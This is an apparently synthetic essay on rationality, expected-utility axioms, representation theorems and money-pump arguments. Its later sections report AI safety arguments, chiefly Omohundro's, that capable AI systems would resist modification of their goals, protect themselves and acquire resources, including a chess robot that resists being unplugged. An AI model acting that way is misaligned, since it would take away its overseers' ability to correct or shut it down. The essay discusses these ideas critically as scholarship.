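# Human rationality and expected-utility maximisation: does the formal standard apply to every agent?

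## What "rational" means in human life and in decision theory

Rationality is a standard for judging beliefs and choices. In ordinary life, people apply it by asking for reasons. A rational person has decent reasons for what she thinks and does, and changes her mind when those reasons no longer hold. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice used in economics, philosophy and statistics, uses the same word for a property of preferences. There, an agent (a person, an animal, a firm, a computer program, anything that chooses) is rational when its preferences are consistent enough that we can describe it as maximising expected utility. Expected utility is roughly the average value to the agent of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The two uses overlap, and people switch between them without noticing. We need to distinguish them before we can sensibly ask whether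 the formal standard applies to every agent.

### Ignoring reasons and choosing inconsistently

*Structural Rationality* (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates a failure to respond to reasons with a man who bets his life savings on a horse. His friends call him irrational, meaning that he ignored excellent reasons to keep the money.

A woman is choosing between three cars. She prefers the second to the first because it is faster, the third to the second because it is safer, and the first to the third because it is beautiful. A decision theorist will call these preferences irrational without knowing anything about cars. They run in a circle, so she has no ranking from best to worst, and whichever car she picks, she likes another one better. (The example adapts one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).)

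The gambler's preferences, unlike hers, may be consistent. If he cares enough about a long shot at a fortune, the bet may be the best option by his own preferences. She may not share his fault either, since speed, safety and beauty are all good reasons to like a car. Beliefs give a clearer example of attitudes that are reasonable separately but inconsistent together. Suppose the evidence about some claim is loose enough to permit either 61% confidence that it is true or 40% confidence that it is false. Either number would be reasonable by itself, but someone who holds both has probabilities that add up to 101%.

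Philosophers disagree about how deep this division between coherence and responding to reasons goes. John Broome and some others use the word "rationality" for coherence alone. Broome's argument uses Lois, who eats a piece of fish without knowing that it contains salmonella. She had a decisive reason not to eat it, but nobody would call her irrational. Defenders of the reasons view reply that only the reasons her evidence makes available to her count. But if her evidence consists entirely of her own mental states, responding to it begins to look like another kind of coherence among them, and the division may collapse. It probably survives because of cases like that of a baseball fan who honestly overrates the evidence that her team will win today. She believes more than her evidence supports, but none of her mental states conflict, so she would pass a test for coherence alone.

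Ordinary speakers seem to recognise some of this, though they divide it up differently. Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good*, asked 465 adults in Canada and the United States for five adjectives describing a person of sound judgment. "Rational" came up 61 times and "reasonable" 49. "Rational" tended to appear with "objective" and "informed", and "reasonable" with "sensible" and "understanding". An earlier paper, *Folk standards of sound judgment*, found a similar split across five of the world's most widely spoken languages, with "rational" linked more to the individual's own preferences and "reasonable" more to social norms. So the gambler's friends might, on reflection, settle for "unreasonable". But when Grossmann and colleagues then collected ratings of rational and reasonable people, they asked how society in general sees such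 people, so the ratings measure a stereotype rather than a standard that anyone would defend under questioning.

### Kacelnik's three meanings

In 2006, the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik considered whether animals can be rational and found that the answer depended on how each discipline used the word. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, summarises the three meanings he distinguished. Philosophers and psychologists care about the process of thought, and whether beliefs respond to appropriate reasons. Kacelnik called this PP-rationality, but if it also covers actions, as Veit suggests it should, "reason-based rationality" is a plainer name. Economists consider only whether the pattern of choices is consistent enough to count as maximising expected utility (E-rationality, or economic rationality). Biologists call behaviour rational if it maximises reproductive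 success in the environment where it evolved (B-rationality, or biological rationality).

An addict can be economically rational without being rational in either of the other senses. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, point out that behaviour which maximises drug intake passes the economic test, since that test doesn't assess which goals deserve pursuit. The same behaviour may wreck the addict's health and go against every reason she has. Melis and Monsó add that the economic notion is broad enough to cover a digestive system, and the biological one every successful plant. They therefore consider both notions useless for settling whether humans are the only rational animals. Both can still be useful elsewhere, and Melis and Monsó call biological rationality perfectly respectable for other purposes.

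It is unclear whether biological rationality implies economic rationality. Melis and Monsó hold that it does, because they read biological rationality as maximisation with fitness as the goal. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, credit Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio with showing that the economists' consistency axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. For example, an animal may sensibly experiment with options that yield less energy in the short term than it could get elsewhere. Much of this disagreement may be about how to score the animal's choices. An observer who scores them by energy per visit will find them inconsistent, even though a little sampling may maximise the animal's offspring over a lifetime.

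### Expected utility, with an umbrella

The formal theory starts from preferences. Decision theorists write A ≽ B when an agent finds A at least as desirable as B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the agent strictly prefers A. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B. The options an agent ranks include lotteries, which yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A raffle ticket is a lottery in this sense, and so is a surgical operation with a known success rate.

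Probability here usually means degree of belief, or how confident the agent is that something will happen. The mathematics doesn't require this interpretation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form in 1944, used objective chances instead.

"Utility" is the word most likely to mislead. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill used it to mean pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists today use it for a number that measures preference, so saying that an outcome has more utility for someone just means that she prefers it. Utility also differs from money. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to do so. Nor does utility have to be selfish, since a utility function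 can represent the preferences of a parent who would rather die than lose a child.

The expected utility of an act a is then

EU(a) = Σ P(s) · U(outcome of a in s),

where the sum runs over every possible state of the world s, P(s) is the probability of that state, and U is the utility of what the act leads to if that state is the real one. Suppose someone is leaving for a walk and puts the chance of rain at 0.3. Staying dry with her hands free is worth 10 to her, staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 8, and getting wet is worth 0.

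| | No rain (0.7) | Rain (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 10 | 0 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 8 | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 = 8 |

She should take it. With these utilities the break-even chance of rain is 0.2, and below that she should leave it at home.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed deriving numbers like the 8 from an agent's attitude to lotteries. We set the best outcome, staying dry with her hands free, at 10 and the worst, getting soaked, at 0. We then offer her a choice between carrying the umbrella for certain and a gamble between those two outcomes, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens when the gamble gives her an 80% chance of the best outcome, carrying the umbrella is worth 8.

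The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature. Doubling every utility and adding 1 gives 21, 17 and 1, and taking the umbrella still wins, by 17 to 15. But the relative spacing of the utilities can change the decision. Lowering the original 8 to 6 keeps the three outcomes in the same order, yet leaving the umbrella now wins, by 7 to 6, so a ranking of outcomes is not enough information for decisions under risk.

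The formula also assumes that the act has no bearing on the state, which is reasonable for umbrellas and rain. Robert Nozick's Newcomb problem (1969) drops this assumption. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $1 million in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take an open box holding $1,000. Evidential decision theorists weight each outcome by its probability given the act. Treating dollars as utility, they get 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Causal decision theorists reply that the money is already there or it isn't, so taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 richer in either case. Each camp maximises expected utility by its own definition, so expected-utility maximisation covers a family of theories under which opposite choices can be rational.

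### The four axioms

Expected-utility theory applies to an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions, even if the agent has no utilities written down anywhere. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version has four such conditions.

Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options, so that for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. This is easy to accept for two investment portfolios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder comparison, between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Someone may have no view about which is better, which is different from thinking them exactly equal.

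Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok for a holiday, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, must like Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam. The car buyer violates this axiom, and some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, see nothing wrong with doing so when different features become salient in different comparisons. Broome replies that if the comparison changes what she would be getting, the description of the car should include that change, and if it doesn't, it should not affect how desirable the car is. This is a neat answer, but it preserves transitivity by allowing a good deal of freedom in how we describe an option.

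Independence requires that if A ≽ B, then {pA, (1−p)C} ≽ {pB, (1−p)C} for any C and any p, where {pA, (1−p)C} is a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Suppose the traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok will go to Amsterdam if a coin lands tails, whatever she chooses. She should still want Cardiff on heads, because the outcome the two lotteries share should make no difference. Many people violate independence in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, even though the principle is hard to reject when stated abstractly.

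Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no odds could balance them. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B. If A is finding ten dollars, B an uneventful afternoon and C death, continuity implies that some chance of death is small enough to accept for ten dollars. Many people insist that none is, yet they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

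Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four of these conditions exactly when some utility function represents its preferences over lotteries as maximising expected utility. In decision theory, an agent is coherent if it satisfies axioms like these. A coherent agent can still have bad aims or false beliefs, and both the addict and the man with the horse may be coherent.

### Maximising without calculating

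The theorem concerns what an agent's preferences are like, not how the agent arrives at them. The classic illustration, from Milton Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), is an expert billiard player who makes his shots as if he could instantly work out the angles from formulas. Friedman did not suppose that players do this. In the passage, which the economics site Evonomics quotes, he is confident in the description because people who could not somehow reach much the same result would not be expert players. By analogy, an as-if maximiser is an agent that chooses as if it were maximising some utility function, whether or not it calculates one.

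Calculating expected utility can even be a poor way to maximise it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an agent who can turn left, turn right, or sit down and compute the expected utility of each turn before choosing. If computing takes time or effort, one of the two turns generally has a higher expected utility than computing does. A musician who stopped to evaluate every possible next note would ruin the performance. Habits such as brushing one's teeth in the morning take almost no thought and may be very good ways of maximising expected utility.

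This leaves open what the utilities and probabilities are, if the agent isn't computing with them. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic reading, on which they are psychologically real states, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent the agent's preferences. Philosophers tend to favour the mentalistic reading and economists the behaviouristic. The reading also affects what the axioms require. If preference is just choice, completeness holds automatically, because whatever an agent does when faced with two options counts as a preference. But people may fail to satisfy completeness if preference is a judgment.

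Okasha argues that the mentalistic reading suits descriptive work and the behaviouristic one suits normative work. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, relays an argument that raises a worry about the second claim. The argument is that a theory which infers preferences from choices has too little normative force, because it cannot restrict what an agent does in a novel situation. If a person's preferences are whatever her choices reveal, she has nothing yet to be consistent with when she faces an entirely new choice.

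### Ideal, fact and advice

A normative claim is about how an agent ought to choose, a descriptive claim is about how it does choose, and a prescriptive claim is about what a limited agent should do to choose better. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, Bell, Raiffa and Tversky direct prescriptive claims at normal people who want to be rational but have not thought about how they decide, or cannot follow the procedure they would like to use. Economists have long made this distinction. Friedman opens his essay with John Neville Keynes's version of it and Keynes's complaint that confusing the kinds of claim had caused "many mischievous errors".

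Nearly everyone would fail if offered £100 to find the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds. An ideal agent is certain of everything that follows from what it knows, so it would be certain of the answer, 181 and 457, at once. People accept the same arithmetic but can't work out the answer in time. The ideal is therefore false as a description of people, but that alone does not refute it as an ideal. It is still poor advice, because nobody can follow it. Advising people to use a calculator would be more helpful, but the axioms don't include that advice.

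Prediction also differs from description, because a theory can describe an agent's choices correctly while being wrong about what produces them. For example, a commuter who has carried an umbrella every working day for ten years could be an expected-utility maximiser with the utilities in the table who lives somewhere wet, or she could habitually pick up whatever is hanging by the door. Her record fits both explanations equally well. Testing whether the theory predicts her choices takes a new case, such as a morning when she puts the chance of rain at 0.05. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of 9.5, against 8 for taking it, so a maximiser would leave it and someone acting from habit would take it.

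Suppose a woman carries an umbrella in the sunshine, although doing so doesn't maximise her expected utility. No record of her behaviour, however long, can show whether she has made a mistake. Showing that requires an argument that she ought to satisfy the theory's axioms. Expected utility theory is still the prevailing account of how to pursue one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), but philosophers and economists have developed rivals to it around four kinds of case: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, probabilities too vague to express as a single number, and aversion to risk itself.

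## What the representation theorems prove about an arbitrary agent

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the four axioms with expected-utility maximisation in both directions. Any agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms. The more surprising converse is that if an agent satisfies the axioms, some well-defined objective fits its behaviour. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, considers this converse useful for evaluating AI systems. The proof applies whether the agent is a person, an animal or a computer program, but the theorem doesn't establish whether any particular agent satisfies the axioms.

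### Building utilities out of choices

Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We set u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0. By continuity, some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good to her as Bangkok. If that gamble gives her a 0.6 chance of Cardiff and a 0.4 chance of Amsterdam, then u(Bangkok) = 0.6.

This is how we measured the value of carrying an umbrella, but there we simply assumed that people value gambles by their expected utility. The proof shows that the axioms leave the traveller no alternative. Offer her a half chance of Bangkok and a half chance of Amsterdam. By independence, we can replace Bangkok with the gamble she likes equally well, and she will like the whole package as much as before. She now has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of Cardiff, and goes to Amsterdam otherwise. Any lottery over the three cities reduces in this way to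 a single chance of Cardiff, which equals the lottery's expected utility. She prefers a larger chance of Cardiff to a smaller one, again by independence, so she ranks all the lotteries by expected utility. (The last step needs independence to carry over strict preferences as well as weak ones. The proof also assumes that she treats a lottery whose prizes are lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery it reduces to.)

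So once she is indifferent at 0.6, the axioms require her to prefer Bangkok to a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, which is worth only 0.5. That single measurement determines her preferences between infinitely many lotteries, nearly all of which nobody will ever offer her.

As with the umbrella, the scale and zero point are arbitrary. If u represents her preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The theorem therefore gives no absolute level of utility or way to compare one agent's utility with another's. Two travellers could have identical preferences over every lottery even though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, Cardiff is a dream come true for one and the best of a bad lot for the other.

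### Deriving beliefs from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have given probabilities. But a mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit has to rely on her own opinion of the weather. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that preferences can reveal such opinions too. His agent chooses between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world.

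Suppose a person can choose to win a prize either if it rains tomorrow or if a coin lands heads. If she chooses rain, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. We can estimate her probability for rain more precisely with a draw from 100 numbered tickets that she considers equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 29 of the tickets, but would rather bet on any 31 of them than on rain, her probability for rain is about 0.3. Savage assumed that states can be divided as finely as necessary, so that such comparisons determine exactly one number. An agent that satisfies all his axioms has a unique probability function, and a utility function unique up to scale and zero point, which together represent its preferences as maximising expected utility.

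An agent's bets reveal her probabilities only if a prize is worth the same to her in every state. Savage's axiom of state neutrality requires this. If the prize is an ice cream, she might stake it on sunshine because she likes ice cream on hot days. Without the axiom, the probabilities are no longer unique. Someone who thinks rain is 30% likely and values prizes equally in any weather makes the same choices as someone who thinks it is 50% likely but values prizes at 0.6 times their usual utility in the rain and 1.4 times in the dry. Both give prizes in the rain a weight of 0.3 and prizes in the dry a weight of 0.7, so we can't tell from their choices which of them expects more rain.

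Savage's theorem also requires an agent to have preferences over some acts that nobody could perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. We can ask a person to imagine this act, but it is hard to see what a pigeon's preference about it would be. Savage's axioms also exclude an agent that is indifferent between all acts, although such an agent could still believe that rain is more likely than snow.

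### Testing a finite record of purchases

Real evidence about an agent consists of a limited number of choices. A theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 covers this situation for an agent that buys bundles of goods at various prices. It uses revealed preferences, which are inferred from what an agent chose when other options were available.

Suppose there are two goods. At prices (1, 2), the agent buys the bundle (2, 4), meaning two units of the first good and four of the second. At prices (2, 1), it buys (4, 2).

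| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 2 + 8 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 8 + 2 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

On the first occasion, the agent could have bought (4, 2) and had 2 left over to spend on more of either good. If more is better, it must strictly prefer (2, 4) to (4, 2). By the same reasoning, on the second occasion it must strictly prefer (4, 2) to (2, 4). No utility function that gives more utility to more goods can fit both purchases. A function that gives everything the same utility would fit them, but it would fit any purchases.

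Afriat's test also checks longer chains, in which one purchase reveals a preference for A over B, another for B over C, and so on. The data pass if no chain leads from a bundle A to a bundle Z that the agent bought when A was strictly cheaper. Economists call this condition the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. Afriat's theorem is that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchased bundle the best the agent could afford. (A concave function has no upward bends, so extra units of a good never become more valuable as the agent gets more of it.) As Andrews notes, an agent that passes cannot fail any other test of utility maximisation on the same data.

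The Critical Cost Efficiency Index, or CCEI, measures how badly an agent's choices contradict each other. It is the largest factor, up to 1, by which we can multiply every budget so that no contradictions remain. In the example, the rejected bundle cost 8 out of a budget of 10 both times. At any factor above 0.8, the bundle is still strictly affordable both times, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8 the contradiction disappears, so the CCEI is 0.8. Experimenters use this score for people and for language models.

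A CCEI score of 1 doesn't quite guarantee consistency. Suppose an agent buys (2, 2) at prices (1, 1), when (3, 1) would have cost the same. It then buys (3, 1) for 7 at prices (2, 1), when (2, 2) would have cost 6. These choices violate GARP, but the CCEI is still 1 because shrinking the first budget by any amount removes the conflict. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random avoids such coincidences with probability one, provided the agent spends its whole budget and responds only to current prices and income.

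A more serious limit is that an agent can pass some tests even if it picks its bundles by rolling dice. If prices stay the same and only income changes, the smaller budget never allows the bundle bought with the larger one, so any agent that always spends everything will pass. The agent can contradict itself only if the budgets cross. Even after a demanding test, many utility functions fit the data, and they may imply different next purchases. Consistency also doesn't make any of them a good objective. Andrews makes the same point about Federico Echenique and Kota Saito's 2015 test for choices under uncertainty, saying that a model that passes has some probabilities and utilities that fit its choices, but both could be terrible.

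### Any behaviour maximises something

An agent has an apple. It pays a penny to exchange the apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to exchange the carrot for an apple. It has an apple again but is three pennies poorer.

Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana at one o'clock, another to swap the banana for a carrot at two, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple at three. If the outcomes are just apple, banana and carrot, its preferences are circular and no utility function fits them. But we can also include the time in each outcome. The agent may then prefer a banana to an apple at one, a carrot to a banana at two, and an apple to a carrot at three, each by more than a penny's worth. These preferences aren't circular, and the agent maximised its utility with every swap.

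This trick works for anything. We can list what the agent would do in every situation, given everything that has happened so far, then assign a utility of 1 to each action on the list and 0 to every other action. The agent's behaviour then maximises utility at every step. Even a rock maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to lying still and 0 to everything else. The shopper who failed Afriat's test passes if we count goods bought on Monday and Tuesday as different goods.

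Even in the traveller's case, where the axioms place exact constraints on choices between lotteries, her choices conflict only if Bangkok is the same outcome each time. Someone defending her could treat Bangkok and Bangkok after turning down a coin toss as different outcomes, and then there is no conflict. So the theorems have content only once we have fixed a set of outcomes, and they don't specify how to do that.

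In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this point against the idea that coherence alone would make an advanced AI system pursue goals. A reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reconstructs his argument from the premises that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that some behaviour isn't goal-directed. It follows that maximising a utility function does not imply being goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains being goal-directed as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A robot that just twitches because its motors are connected to a random number generator isn't goal-directed in this sense, yet some utility function gives the highest score to exactly those twitches.

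Shah's argument is valid, and the first reply accepts that it is technically sound. Both replies still maintain that coherence and goal-directedness are connected. They may well be, if agents with circular preferences lose resources, or if developers select for agents that get things done. But these are claims about what happens to agents in the world, which don't follow from the theorems and need separate evidence.

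### Who decides what counts as the same outcome?

John Broome answers the triviality objection by restricting how finely we may describe outcomes. On his view, we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A change in the time from one o'clock to two doesn't normally give anyone a reason to change her mind about carrots and bananas. So the fruit trader's outcomes are just apple, banana and carrot, and its preferences are circular after all.

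The restriction still permits some redescription, as it should. Amartya Sen imagined a guest who, out of politeness, never takes the largest slice of cake. She takes the middle-sized slice when offered three, but the smaller slice when offered only the two smaller ones. Her preference between those two slices seems to reverse. But taking the middle-sized slice when it is the largest and taking it when a larger one is left for someone else are different acts, and it is reasonable to care about the difference.

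Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, find this kind of defence unsatisfactory. The guest had apparently violated a rule that an option chosen from a larger menu should still be chosen from a smaller one that contains it. Once the description of each slice includes what it leaves for the other guest, the two menus have no options in common, so the rule survives only trivially, because it no longer applies to them. They find that the strategy does even worse against Allais's counterexample to independence. A proper theory of the redescription, based on regret or disappointment, can preserve the axiom or reproduce the choices Allais defended, but not both. In their view, one eventually has to decide whether to defend the axiom or the choices that violate it.

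Broome's restriction also depends on judgments about what there is reason to prefer, a problem that matters more for an arbitrary agent. Economic rationality was supposed to require only consistency, whatever the agent's reasons, but under this restriction we need some reason-based standard of rationality to determine what counts as inconsistent. We can usually make these judgments about other people because we know roughly what they care about.

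It is less clear what could replace those judgments for a pigeon. A biologist might argue from fitness that seed at dawn and seed at noon are different outcomes for a bird that has fasted overnight, but that the colour of the tray makes no difference. This is sensible, but it relies on biological rationality. For a machine, we could ask what its designers built it to do, although it may have learned to do something else. If we know only that an agent chooses, we have no history or purpose to consult.

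We could try to settle the matter by observing the agent's behaviour. If the fruit trader has preferences about the time, then delaying the first offer by an hour should change what it accepts, whereas if its preferences are circular, the delay should make no difference. This test could rule out the explanation based on time. But then someone could propose that the agent's utilities depend on how many trades it has made, and after that on something else. At some point we have to reject these proposals because they are too complicated.

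Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, follow roughly this approach. They ask how much more likely a pattern of behaviour is to arise from optimising a sparse reward function, which gives rewards in only some situations, than from a less goal-directed process, such as randomly choosing a policy (a rule that specifies an action for every situation). The rock's utility function is far from sparse, because it gives utility at every step. In one experiment, they generated 10,000 small artificial environments with ten states and four actions each. They found the best policy for random rewards in half of the environments and chose random policies in the rest. A simple classifier could partly tell the two kinds of policy apart, mainly because optimal policies stayed in the same state less often.

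They also fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama-2-7B, some with a training signal from a single token (a word or piece of a word) in each text and others with a signal from every token. A classifier using the models' internal activations could tell the two kinds apart, including on a second set of maths problems. This is weaker evidence, since detecting how a model was trained is very different from detecting a goal. The experiments do show that restricting which utility functions count can make it worth asking whether an agent maximises one, though the restriction to sparse rewards is the researchers' choice.

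### Goals and mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that simplicity, a neutral way to choose in much of science, fails for a closely related problem. The problem is to work out what a person wants from what she does, while allowing for her mistakes.

An agent can be modelled as a reward function R, which describes what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer knows the agent's policy π completely, so watching the agent for longer would add nothing. The observer's task is to find the right pair of p and R, with p(R) = π.

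Without further assumptions, an agent's reward function cannot be inferred from its policy. For any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces π. Someone who loses a chess game may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. An assistant that tried to serve such a person could go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, under some possible reward function its shortfall from the best achievable result is at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have under any reward function.

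The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair, where simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. But three absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible:

| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing (every reward is 0) | It follows π regardless |
| To do exactly what π prescribes | It takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward |
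| To avoid doing what π prescribes | It takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward |

The second of these is the triviality objection again, with its utility of 1 for whatever the agent does. All three are simple because any correct pair contains enough information to compute π, and a few extra lines of code turn π into any of them. A similarly small addition turns every sensible answer into its opposite. If a program describes someone who wants health and pursues it imperfectly, adding two minus signs makes it describe someone who wants illness but imperfectly pursues the opposite. Both programs produce the same behaviour, and the second is hardly any longer.

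These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true answer is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible answer is considerably more complicated than the absurd ones, because a full account of human error would need so much detail. For example, it would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the argument doesn't need it, because the problem remains even if wanting health and wanting illness are equally simple answers.

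People do understand one another, and often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how well they plan, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones would let a machine infer the rest. Economists who read preferences directly from choices make a very strong normative assumption, that people make no mistakes in pursuing what they want.

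Two shopping trips can be enough to prove that no single utility function fits an agent's purchases, provided that the goods are the same on both trips and that more is better, but no number of consistent trips can prove that the next one will fit. If we somehow knew that an agent satisfied the axioms over a fixed set of outcomes, we could deduce choices we had never seen it make, as with the traveller and her coin toss. We would still need to know something about the agent besides its choices to call the utility function its goal, or a departure from it a mistake.

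## Whether agents that break the axioms must lose out

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only to agents that satisfy the axioms, and it doesn't guarantee that any do. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, all sufficiently capable agents, including machines that nobody has built yet, must satisfy the axioms and therefore maximise expected utility. The reasoning is that an agent that breaks the axioms will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return, and capable agents don't do that.

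### From axioms to vulnerabilities

The argument comes from Steve Omohundro, whose company was working on AI systems that could improve themselves. He observed that it is hard to show that an AI system with a complicated history will obey a particular list of axioms, and thought it more convincing to show that a system loses out by disobeying them (Omohundro 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*). He used the word "vulnerability" for a weakness that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. His simplest example was a driver with circular preferences between three cities, who wastes time and energy going round and round.

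In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) concluded that self-improving systems converge on the kind of agent described in von Neumann's economics. A system that can rewrite itself could look for vulnerabilities and remove them before they cause any harm. Omohundro contrasted this with a bird he remembered, which attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. Natural selection would have removed this habit only if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers.

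In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted from this that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a chess robot that resists being unplugged because it would win no more games once switched off. But he added that a system has an incentive to remove its irrationalities only if doing so is "not too expensive in terms of resources".

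Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, developed the argument in his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He opens by asking why anyone should think expected utility is the best way to make decisions, rather than just a formalism that academics like. He answers that many different theorems connect expected utility with not defeating your own purposes.

### A penny for the same slice

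Yudkowsky's *Expected utility formalism* illustrates the cost of circular preferences with pizza. Someone about to get a mushroom slice can pay a penny to switch to pineapple, which she prefers. Suppose she also prefers onion to pineapple and mushroom to onion, and each switch is worth several pennies to her. A seller can charge her a penny each time to switch from mushroom to pineapple, then to onion, then back to mushroom, leaving her three pennies poorer, like the fruit trader. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* classifies this behaviour as a dominated strategy, because she could have had the same slice and kept her money. A series of trades that does this to an agent is called a money pump.

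The seller's scheme fails if she looks ahead. Suppose she knows about all three offers and that the seller will make each one only if she accepts the one before. She can then reason backwards. If she is holding an onion slice, she will pay to swap it for mushroom. Accepting onion therefore means ending up with mushroom after paying three pennies, and she would rather stop at pineapple. So she buys the pineapple slice for a penny and turns down the onion. She likes pineapple more than mushroom, so nobody has exploited her.

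The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), gives a version that works on people with foresight. The seller first asks for a penny to go away and leave her with her mushroom slice. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for onion, free of charge. If she refuses that too, he will offer to swap it for pineapple, also free. She again reasons backwards:

| Offer | What refusing would lead to | What she does |
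|---|---|---|
| Pineapple for mushroom | Mushroom | Accepts, because she prefers pineapple |
| Onion for mushroom | Pineapple | Accepts, because she prefers onion |
| Mushroom and no further offers, for a penny | Onion | Pays, because she prefers mushroom |

She pays a penny for a slice she could have kept by refusing three times, and she knew the whole schedule of offers in advance, so her preferences seem to be at fault. The argument assumes that only the options still open to her should affect each choice, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. Without that assumption, she could resolve at the start to refuse every offer and keep refusing even when the seller offers a pineapple slice she would rather have.

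This pump rules out circles of strict preference, but transitivity requires more than that. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. She can't tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, and is indifferent in both cases, but she can tell one from three and prefers three. She violates transitivity, but her strict preferences don't form a circle, so the pizza seller's trick wouldn't work on her. Gustafsson's further pumps for people like her don't assume that her preferences are complete, though one assumes that even a tiny cost would end her indifference. Transitivity also fails for someone who prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom but can't compare onion with mushroom, and Gustafsson rules this out only by assuming completeness.

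The case for independence is similar. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, but prefers a ticket for Bangkok on heads and Amsterdam on tails to a ticket for Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails. She holds the first ticket and would pay more than £1 to avoid swapping it for the second. A travel agent asks for £1 to leave her alone. If she refuses and the coin lands heads, he will offer her Cardiff instead of Bangkok. She knows she would accept, so refusing to pay amounts to swapping her ticket for the second one. She therefore pays, although she could have kept her ticket for free by refusing both the payment and the later swap. This money pump doesn't require completeness, but it rules out only reversals like hers. Gustafsson needs completeness again to get the stronger form of independence that the theorem uses.

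### Betting on both sides of a claim

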